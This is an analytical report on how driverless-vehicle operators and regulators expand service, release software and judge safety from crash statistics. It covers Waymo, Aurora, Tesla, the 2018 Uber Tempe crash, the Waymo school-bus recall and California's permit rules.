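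Other criticisms are stronger. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. Waymo's weighting by district may not fully correct for this if its cars use the quieter streets within a district more than human drivers do. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than an attentive, sober driver.

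*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It covers every company that files crash reports and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method can't show whether the cars crash more or less often than people do.

### Taking the totals somewhere new

In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that the company's cars were involved in an estimated 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*. That figure is good evidence about the streets where Waymo has been driving, but for a county with no driverless miles, the rule of three gives no upper limit on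 the rate of such collisions.

Some of the evidence transfers, since pedestrians in Sacramento behave much like pedestrians in Phoenix. Waymo also argues that good results confirm its process for approving each release, and so raise confidence that new areas will turn out similarly. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the relevant sample size the number of expansions instead of the number of miles. Waymo's injury-crash rate is well below the benchmark in all five cities. If each new city were an independent trial, five successes out of five would still leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 45% on the chance that the next one fails, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

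Freeways differ from city streets much more than one city differs from another. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because it has too few freeway miles, so even an excellent total is not direct evidence of freeway safety. Minor crashes are also a poor guide to serious ones on freeways. On city streets, Waymo's cars had about 60 injury crashes for every one that killed or seriously injured somebody. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so a larger share of injury crashes is likely to be serious on a freeway.

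The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The number of such encounters is a better measure of this than miles driven. If the cars handle 59 independent lane closures without an error, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 closures without an error, and below 0.1% takes 3,000. Closures staged on a test track can help reach these numbers, but they include only the layouts that testers thought to build.

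Regulators can't do even the citywide calculation for most other companies. Operators must report crashes, but ConsumerAffairs notes that they generally don't have to disclose how many miles their cars drive or whether those miles are automated.

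## Adding places, conditions and vehicles

Miles driven in one setting are limited evidence about another, so operators try to expand a service in steps small enough to learn from. A step can change the area, road speeds, weather, hours, who may ride, the number of vehicles, the vehicle itself, or whether a person sits behind the wheel. Some changes make driving harder, such as moving to 65 mph roads, where cars take longer to stop. Adding cars doesn't make any single trip harder, but it gives rare failures more chances to occur and creates more work for remote staff. Opening the service to the public after employees have used it mostly changes who is exposed to a failure and how many people will tolerate it.

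### One change at a time

Suppose the freeway company adds evening hours and light rain in the same week, and hard braking rises from 2 to 4 events per 1,000 miles. Either change could be the cause. If the company had added only the evening hours, its engineers would know to investigate those first.

The logs can partly make up for this because they record the time and a rain reading for each mile, so engineers can compare dry evenings with wet afternoons. That doesn't work for a change that affects every mile, such as new sensors or an empty driver's seat. The company then has to keep some unchanged cars on the same roads at the same hours for comparison.

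Going one step at a time is slow. If each step takes two months, seven steps take more than a year, and the company cannot keep the season from changing in that time. Separate steps also miss combinations, and seven kinds of change can be paired in 21 ways. For example, a car that has driven on dry nights and wet afternoons has not yet encountered headlights glaring off a wet road.

Delay can also lead to more injuries if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. At the rates in Waymo's crash comparison, five million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars would mean about 15 more injury crashes. But the company can count those crashes against waiting only if it already has reason to think the rates will hold in the new conditions, and the step is supposed to establish that.

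### Waymo's order for a new city

Waymo typically starts by having people drive its cars to map the streets, according to *Waymo’s robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo next removes the specialist and opens rides to employees, then to members of the public in batches, and finally to anyone with the app.

San Diego went through most of this in about a year. SanDiegoVille (2025) described Waymo cars mapping Little Italy, Hillcrest and other neighbourhoods during 2025. On 8 July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that cars there would soon drive without a specialist, at first only for employees. The state permitted Waymo to carry passengers in August (Engadget, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026), and the first public riders followed in September. Phoenix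 had taken much longer, with the first early riders in 2017 and the first driverless public rides in 2020 (Waymo, 2022).

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in five cities, including San Antonio, in November 2025. Employees would be the only passengers at first, according to The Robot Report. In San Antonio, a limited number of public riders joined at the start of 2026, and everyone could ride by October, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The flood and the recall that followed came between those two steps. Dallas, another of the five cities, opened to everyone on 4 August (Waymo, 2026).

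San Diego's employee-only stage lasted about two months at most. Fifty cars, each driving the 50,000 miles a year assumed earlier, would cover some 400,000 miles in that time. Even if they had no serious crashes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the serious crash rate at about 7 per million miles, more than thirty times the human benchmark. So this stage can't show on its own that the cars are safe in San Diego.

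Local validation can show whether the vehicles drive differently in a new city. Waymo compares its performance in each new city with a baseline from its existing ones, looks for local peculiarities, and adjusts the software where needed. Hard braking and hesitant turns are common enough that a difference can appear within thousands of miles. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) mentions months of local validation, but the only safety figure it gives is the company-wide comparison with human drivers, which comes from other cities.

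Waymo treats vehicles in a similar way. It began rolling out its new van, the Ojai, in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, according to the Los Angeles Times, before the public launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo would have had a good chance of finding any problem with the van's sensors on streets it already knew. Its next vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, was still driving with a specialist aboard in July.

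### What Waymo's release criteria decide

Waymo has published the reasoning behind its approvals, but not the thresholds. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's safety case, which aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The safety case covers hazards from the hardware and software design, the car's behaviour on the road, and the running of the service, including remote assistance and maintenance.

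*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo checks before each release. Four concern how the car drives: avoiding collisions, obeying the rules of the road, behaving safely around pedestrians and cyclists, and not blocking other traffic. Two more concern its predicted collision rate and the situations most likely to cause severe injury. The others cover system hazards, cybersecurity, written requirements, known bugs, open risks and monitoring in service.

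To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Waymo predicts its collision rate from real crashes and simulated ones, which estimate what would have happened in a near miss. It compares this rate with an adjusted human benchmark and with its earlier releases.

The criterion on blocking traffic sets target rates for improper stops and for *strandings*, in which someone has to retrieve the car. Waymo described the criterion seven months before the San Francisco power cut left many of its cars waiting at intersections. A target averaged over all of a fleet's driving can seem acceptable even if most of the stops would happen on the same evening.

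The paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, but it cites other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of them. No criterion formally outranks the others. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. An outsider can therefore learn what the board considered but not how close a release came to failing. The board sometimes refuses a release, and according to the paper, single events have blocked entire deployments or restricted active ones.

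When the board approves software, it also decides how to release it. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog, release to the fleet in phases, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage between cities. Favarò and colleagues give rain as a reason for dividing mileage this way. A certain range of rainfall may be within the operational design domain (ODD) everywhere, but one city may get much more of it than another.

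As an invented example, suppose the software causes 0.1 serious crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 5 in heavy rain. If heavy rain falls on 1% of the miles in City A and 5% in City B, the overall rates are about 0.15 and 0.35 per million miles. A fleet that splits 50 million miles evenly between the cities would have about 12 serious crashes, while one that drives 45 million in City A and 5 million in City B would have about 8. But the company would then learn more slowly about City B, where it knows least.

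### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which makes driving systems for heavy trucks, began with a single freight route. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* describes a four-year pilot that covered 3 million miles before the safety driver left the cab. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* reports that Aurora then completed its safety case and began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025.

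Later that year Aurora added night driving on the same route, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. It then added a second route, which its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) announced in October. By February 2026 it had ten routes, according to Aurora (2026), and could drive in bad weather, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

| When | What Aurora added | Driverless miles announced around then |
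|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Dallas to Houston by day | 1,200 |
| Later in 2025 | The same route at night | 20,000 |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso | 100,000 |
| By February 2026 | Bad weather and ten routes in all | 250,000 |

Most of each total came from easier conditions than the ones Aurora was adding. The 20,000 miles reported with the night service came mainly from three trucks driving one route in daytime. Aurora also reports no collisions attributed to its system, but it decides the attribution itself. Even if its attributions are right, 250,000 miles without such a collision give an upper limit of about 12 per million miles.

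Aurora's case for safety therefore depends mostly on its testing, which it says covers nearly 10,000 requirements with 2.7 million tests. It gave those figures to explain why it didn't think its trucks needed anyone in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which builds the trucks, had asked for someone there because the vehicles contained prototype parts, and Aurora moved an observer from the back of the cab to the front. The observer does not drive, so the trucks are still driverless in the sense used here, but outsiders have to rely on Aurora to know whether an observer ever touched the controls.

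Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a next step that introduces new trucks and new hardware together and runs the trucks without the observer. It also sets a target of more than 200 trucks by the end of the year. Aurora had the new trucks on the road by the time of its second-quarter results (Aurora, 2026). It had reached ten driverless trucks in December 2025 and then cut the number, partly to free trucks for validating new routes, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

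If 200 trucks each drove 150,000 miles in a year, they would cover 30 million miles, or 120 times the record of January 2026. Under the bootstrapping formula of Bishop and colleagues, the case for a step of that size depends almost entirely on confidence from before the record began. Aurora could reasonably answer that its trucks will join gradually and that it can stop at any point. But if a fault appears, its engineers will have to work out whether the new hardware, the new truck or the lack of an observer caused it.

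### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with monitors aboard, then began running cars without them, and in 2026 expanded across Texas and into Florida. The service reached San Antonio on 9 November, where its area of 274 square miles is one of Tesla's largest. According to KEDT, the number of Tesla's automated vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. Not every registered car may be carrying passengers, but if they all were, the larger fleet would drive as far in a month as the smaller one in three years.

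Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since the Austin launch. How strongly this suggests they are safe depends on how far they have driven. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have a 47% chance of driving 200,000 miles without one, but only a 0.05% chance of driving 2 million. Tesla's claim also covers only injuries its taxis caused, whereas the human figure includes injuries in crashes that were somebody else's fault. KEDT mentions reports of several collisions during the rollout, which is compatible with the claim.

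Tesla also planned to start selling its Cybercab to private owners in December. It will then need a way to tighten the operating limits on cars it no longer owns.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Waymo, Aurora and Tesla tested their vehicles with a person aboard before running them without one. This stage is supposed to protect the public while the software is unreliable and to record how often it needs help. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 undermined both purposes. Uber was testing a modified Volvo, which was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

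NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions and started predicting her path again. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

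The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her required harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent stops. The safety driver received no alert when that second began. The software also would not brake hard to reduce the speed of a crash it could no longer prevent. If the car had immediately started slowing at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph instead of 39.

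Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

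The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors.

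Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, although its occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no manager whose only job was safety.

NTSB draws on research showing that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails. This limits how much a safety driver can protect the public as the software improves. Suppose the software needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver misses one in 100 of these interventions. One failure then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times better but boredom makes the driver miss one in ten, the rate is unchanged.

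A log with few takeovers is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the software drives well or that the driver has stopped checking. Operators therefore need to measure the driver's attention too. Since the crash, Uber has used cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the site had no record of pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. If each run covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, that makes 560,000 miles, which is only enough to show that the death rate was below about 5 per million miles. More laps would have been a slow way to find the fault, and Uber already had evidence of the hazard. Its driver training used dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones, but Uber had not prepared the software for people crossing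 mid-block.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 under tighter limits. Its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people aboard and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### What doesn't carry over to the next city

The Tempe road also shows how local a hazard can be. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 in the other, and a brick path across the median looked like a walkway. Software that ignores mid-block crossings could drive for a long time without trouble in a district with a crosswalk on every corner. Pedestrian detection carries over well from one city to another, but where pedestrians step into the road depends on how each city has built its streets.

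The same is true of drainage. Waymo's cars in San Antonio had been driving without specialists for several months when one reached the flooded road. Waymo says it finds fewer local peculiarities with each new city, which is plausible for signs, lane markings and driving habits. But a count of peculiarities found so far leaves out those that appear only once every few years, such as flooding on low roads.

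A company must set up some things again in each new place. Waymo has to teach each fire and police department how to deal with its cars, and it needs depots and people who can reach a stranded vehicle.

The season in which a service starts also matters. Waymo began driving in Denver, its most northern service area, without a specialist only after July 2026. The Ojai is better equipped for snowy roads than the car it replaces, but Waymo will have paying passengers aboard during its first driverless winter in Denver unless it suspends the service or bars the public.

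## Releasing new software to a working fleet

Every software update changes a company's service, even if it stays in one city with the same cars. An update can spread problems faster than a move to a new city because the company can send it to every car within days, so a regression appears everywhere the fleet drives. But delaying updates leaves the cars driving with faults that engineers already know how to fix. Operators therefore release new software in stages and keep a way to undo it.

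### From replay to the whole fleet

Engineers first replay sensor logs from recorded drives through the new software and look for scenes that the version in service handles well and the new one does not. Replay is open-loop, so they also run these scenes in a simulator. Every fault found in service becomes another test. These tests protect well against the return of old faults, but a release can pass them all and still fail in a scene nobody has recorded.

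The company then installs the release on a small share of its cars, sometimes with specialists aboard at first, and keeps the old version on the rest for comparison. Software companies call this a *canary release*. Engineers watch frequent events, such as hard braking, improper stops and requests to remote staff, and examine every crash individually.

If nothing looks wrong, the company installs the new version on more of the fleet, perhaps a tenth, then half, then all of it. With more miles, engineers can split the figures by city, hour and type of road. They can also see whether the new version creates more work than the remote staff can handle.

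When a fault appears, the company can *roll back* to the previous version or send out a *hotfix*, a repair issued outside the normal schedule. Rolling back restores software with a known record, but it also removes the release's other improvements, perhaps including repairs to other dangerous faults. A hotfix keeps those improvements, but it is a new release that needs testing and staging, and the fault persists in every car still waiting for it.

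### What a week's trial can reveal

Suppose a new release has a fault that appears on average once every 200,000 miles. The company tries it for a week on 30 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, for a total of 31,500 miles. The expected number of occurrences is 31,500 / 200,000, or about 0.16, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − e^(−0.16), about 15%. The table shows the same calculation for larger shares of a fleet of 3,000 cars.

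| Cars with the new release | Miles in a week | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31,500 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 300 | 315,000 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 3.15 million | 16 | Almost 100% |

A company that went straight from 30 cars to the whole fleet would probably not see the fault in the trial, then see it about 16 times in the following week. By the rule of three, the 30 cars would have to drive for 133 days to have a 95% chance of showing the fault, whereas 300 cars would need 13 days. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 miles is much easier to catch, because the 30 cars would encounter it four or five times on the first day, and the company could roll back with only 1% of the fleet affected.

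Engineers also have to recognise the fault, which is hard if the release only makes a familiar event more common. Suppose the old software brakes hard twice per 1,000 miles. A week's trial of about 31,500 miles should then contain about 63 hard stops, give or take 8. A release that brakes hard three times per 1,000 miles would produce about 95, far outside that range, but one that brakes hard 2.2 times per 1,000 miles would produce about 69, which is within it.

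### The school-bus regression

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too soon. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

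The feature did not cause this dangerous behaviour until another part of the software gave it different predictions, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem. The new prediction method might even have scored better than the old one in its own tests.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, about four weeks after its release date. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo detected this through field monitoring, although no one had issued a citation. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the arm out, and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided on a hotfix, which Waymo rolled out in stages between 5 and 17 November.

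Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

It is unsurprising that a limited release did not expose the fault, given how rare the citations were. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, and received one citation for every 1.5 million miles. A 30-car trial like the one above would have had about a 2% chance of producing such a case.

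Citations undercount the violations. The Austin school district had documented 19 since the start of the school year, and *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reported six in Atlanta since May. The Atlanta count starts before the August release, so some of those cases may have had another cause. Even if all 25 came from this fault, the 30 cars would have had only about a 4% chance of showing it in a week.

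A trial planned around the number of school buses met, instead of miles driven, would probably work better. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, the cars would have met 27,000 in the nine weeks and failed at roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, 30 cars driving bus routes for one school week, each meeting five stopped buses a day, would have had about a 50% chance of showing the fault. If Waymo tested the August release on the road in the weeks before its release date, most of that driving fell in the school holidays, when few school buses run.

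Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a hotfix, and another 18 days to finish installing it. Its chronology includes no rollback, although the software from before 20 August did not have this fault. Installing the hotfix in steps also had a drawback, since the last of the 12 citations came during the installation.

On 20 November the Austin district proposed another stopgap, asking Waymo to stop driving in the district when children board and leave buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The company would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. But a limit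 based on the clock and the school calendar is far more dependable than one based on weather forecasts, and it would have protected the children while Waymo checked that the hotfix worked.

### Violations after the hotfix

Peña told KSAT that the November updates had improved the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". By 1 December, however, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to the district.

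An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on a four-lane road. It sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

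The hotfix stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. It could not help when the software stopped correctly and sent a sensible query, but remote staff answered it wrongly. Tests built from the autumn incidents would probably have missed this failure too, unless they also covered the remote staff.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin has recorded thousands of illegal passes in a school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. That is weak evidence about who is more careful, because people drive nearly all the cars in Austin. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that human drivers and automated vehicles each encountered.

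On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents came after Waymo finished the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query is a step in an investigation and doesn't establish that the hotfix failed.

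The majority alone doesn't show that the hotfix made no difference, because the fleet kept driving and growing. Waymo added about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 18 million in the nine weeks when the fault was widespread. Even if the hotfix had cut violations per mile by 80%, the later period would have produced slightly more of them. Outsiders can't work out the real rate because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA treats the total counts as confidential. Even a large reduction might not be enough, because the recall was supposed to correct the defect and the cars are supposed to stop every time.

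Waymo responded in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Eight months without a citation, some of them during the school term, is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, as happened in the first known event.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the critic Philip Koopman groups the school bus incidents with those involving floods and closed freeway lanes. Waymo began another software update for the closed lanes in June 2026. He argues that in all three cases Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. He also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to repair. Waymo's account of the autumn fault doesn't suggest that it has, because its engineers traced the behaviour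 to a specific interaction and changed the priority that caused it. Koopman's criticism of how the company checks its fixes is stronger, because removing one known cause is not enough to show that the cars now stop for school buses, and the January incident had another cause.

### When a better controller weakens its safety monitor

Many designs pair the controller with a *safety monitor*, a separate and simpler system that brakes when it detects an imminent crash. Developers like this arrangement because they can check the monitor thoroughly once and then keep updating the controller. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of the controller's would-be crashes that it prevents, which gives a simple formula:

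*vehicle's crash rate = controller's crash rate × (1 − coverage)*

If the controller alone would crash 10 times per million miles and the monitor prevents 90% of those crashes, the vehicle crashes once per million miles. An update that halves the controller's rate to 5 should halve the vehicle's rate too, as long as the monitor still prevents 90%.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that condition in a driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network, which they saved at five points in its training. The monitor used a simulated laser scanner and hand-written rules to judge whether the car still had room to brake. They ran each version through 2,400 trips without the monitor, then repeated the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

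The table compares the second version with the fifth, in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, controller and monitor together | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Extra training made the controller 26% less likely to crash by itself, but it made the whole vehicle 18% more likely to crash. The controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, so those that remained were harder for the monitor to prevent. The vehicle's crash rate, averaged over four levels of traffic, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Someone who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

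The result shows that this can happen, and the researchers don't claim it is common. Their car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any car a company would put on a road, and all five versions of the controller came from one training process. Training also helped overall. In ordinary traffic, the car with its monitor crashed about half as often with the fifth version as with the first. But the experiment also favoured the monitor, which could prevent crashes but not cause them. A real monitor can brake for no good reason and get the car hit from behind, and a controller that learns bolder manoeuvres might trigger the monitor more often.

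Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes, which is much more work than assessing each separately. Replaying old near-crashes to the monitor wouldn't be enough, because the new controller gets into different ones. The developers would have to let the new controller drive, in simulation or with a safety driver, and collect the hazards it creates.

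### How much the old miles count

Waymo's school-bus feature and the simulated monitor both show that an update can change the effect of a part it does not modify. Miles driven on an older version are therefore evidence about that version's combination of parts, and every release needs the argument that Bishop and colleagues require, that the change did not reduce safety.

Without that argument, the safety record starts over with each release. Suppose a release drives 18 million miles, about what Waymo's fleet covered in the nine weeks, without a serious crash. The upper limit on its serious-crash rate is then 0.17 per million miles, only slightly below the human benchmark of 0.21. By that time, the next release may be nearly ready.

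A release can be assessed sooner on less serious crashes. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release would have about 12 in 18 million miles. The 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.3 to 1.2, far below the human figure of 3.77, so a few weeks are enough to confirm that the release is still much better than human drivers on this measure. But a release with 50% more injury crashes than its predecessor would have about 18 in the same distance, and chance could easily explain the difference. Pooling the miles from all versions narrows the interval, but it could hide such a regression in the average.

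## Passing the permit stages in California, Arizona and Chinese cities

Operators decide when to open a city and when to send out a release, but governments also make decisions about deployment. Two California agencies each issue permits in stages. Arizona relies mostly on a company's written statement, and Chinese cities have let companies take staff out of the car one seat at a time.

### California's three driving permits

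The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may drive on the state's public roads. Under the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must get three permits in sequence: testing with a driver, testing without one, and *deployment*, which means any operation outside a test programme. The rules cover Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's driving automation scale, so they don't apply to Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

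Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must test its car in controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain (ODD) before testing it on public roads. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Members of the public may ride along during testing, but the company can't charge them.

In California, most companies must drive 50,000 miles with a driver before they can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before they can apply for deployment, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Trucks over 10,000 pounds, which the state previously excluded, need 500,000 miles at each stage, and truck makers may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states. The miles don't have to be free of incidents, but the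 company must report its mileage, crashes and hard braking along with the results, and the DMV judges them.

At every stage the company also submits a description of its safety case. The rules list 14 elements, including the expected use, the ODD, testing, remote assistance, cybersecurity and incident response. The evidence must also address "artificial intelligence safety", which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains as the risks unique to machine learning. The DMV doesn't prescribe a standard for it because no single safety standard exists for automated driving. It expects the company to name the standards and methods it used and explain how its evidence supports the case, but not to hand over all of that evidence.

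A company applying for deployment has to describe the limits in more detail. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must list the conditions its cars can't handle, explain how it identifies bad weather that should make a car stop, and describe what the car then does. It must also certify that the cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the ODD. To cover flooding honestly, the company would have to explain how a car decides that water is too deep to cross, the judgement that failed in San Antonio.

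The DMV approves deployment if testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define that phrase, which leaves the department wide discretion. The company must separately certify that it is satisfied the cars are safe. California's earlier rules also required this certification, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

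Cities cannot approve or reject the permits, but the company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of operation and send the DMV a copy.

### Changes that need a new application

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it changes the automation level, adds a new type of road or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, removes a listed restriction, introduces a new vehicle model, or changes its operating days or hours. Each application needs an updated safety case and, except for low-speed cars, at least 25,000 further test miles across the intended ODD.

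The list closely matches the steps an operator takes when it expands, but it omits new software releases and larger fleets. A deployed fleet can therefore grow from 100 cars to 1,000 without a new application, although the safety case may state the expected fleet size. The software release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses in 2025 would not have needed a new application either.

Requiring approval for every release would have a serious drawback, since it would delay repairs as well as new features. Waymo already took eight weeks to decide on its school-bus hotfix and install it. If the DMV had then taken even a month to review the hotfix, the cars would have driven another month with a known fault, unless Waymo had parked them. Leaving out fleet size is harder to justify, because adding cars is seldom urgent and raises both the expected number of crashes and the load on remote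 staff.

The rules also cover cars that customers own, which Tesla will have to consider when it sells the Cybercab. The manufacturer must not let a privately owned car drive itself until the car has the available software and map updates. If the DMV suspends or restricts the permit, the manufacturer must tell every affected owner and explain why.

### The separate permit to carry passengers

The DMV's permission covers driving. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In 2018 the CPUC started pilot programmes, in which companies could carry passengers but not charge them. In 2020 it added deployment programmes that allow fares. Each programme has a version with a driver and one without, and the company needs the matching DMV permit first. To charge for rides, it must also submit a passenger safety plan, which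 covers matters the DMV largely leaves aside, such as how a blind passenger finds the car. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

Waymo's latest expansion went through both the DMV and the CPUC. Its DMV area had covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. On 21 November 2025 the DMV extended it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California as far as the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). In January 2026 Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a safety plan for the larger area. Engadget reports that the commission gave feedback and at one point suspended the request. On 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision, Waymo announced that it had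 approval for 18 counties.

The commission's review probably delayed Waymo's San Diego service by a few weeks at most, because the company's own testing took up most of the same months. In November 2025 Waymo expected to welcome its first riders there in mid-2026, but in early July its cars in the city still had specialists aboard. When the approval came, Waymo said it was also still validating its technology in Sacramento, according to the Los Angeles Times.

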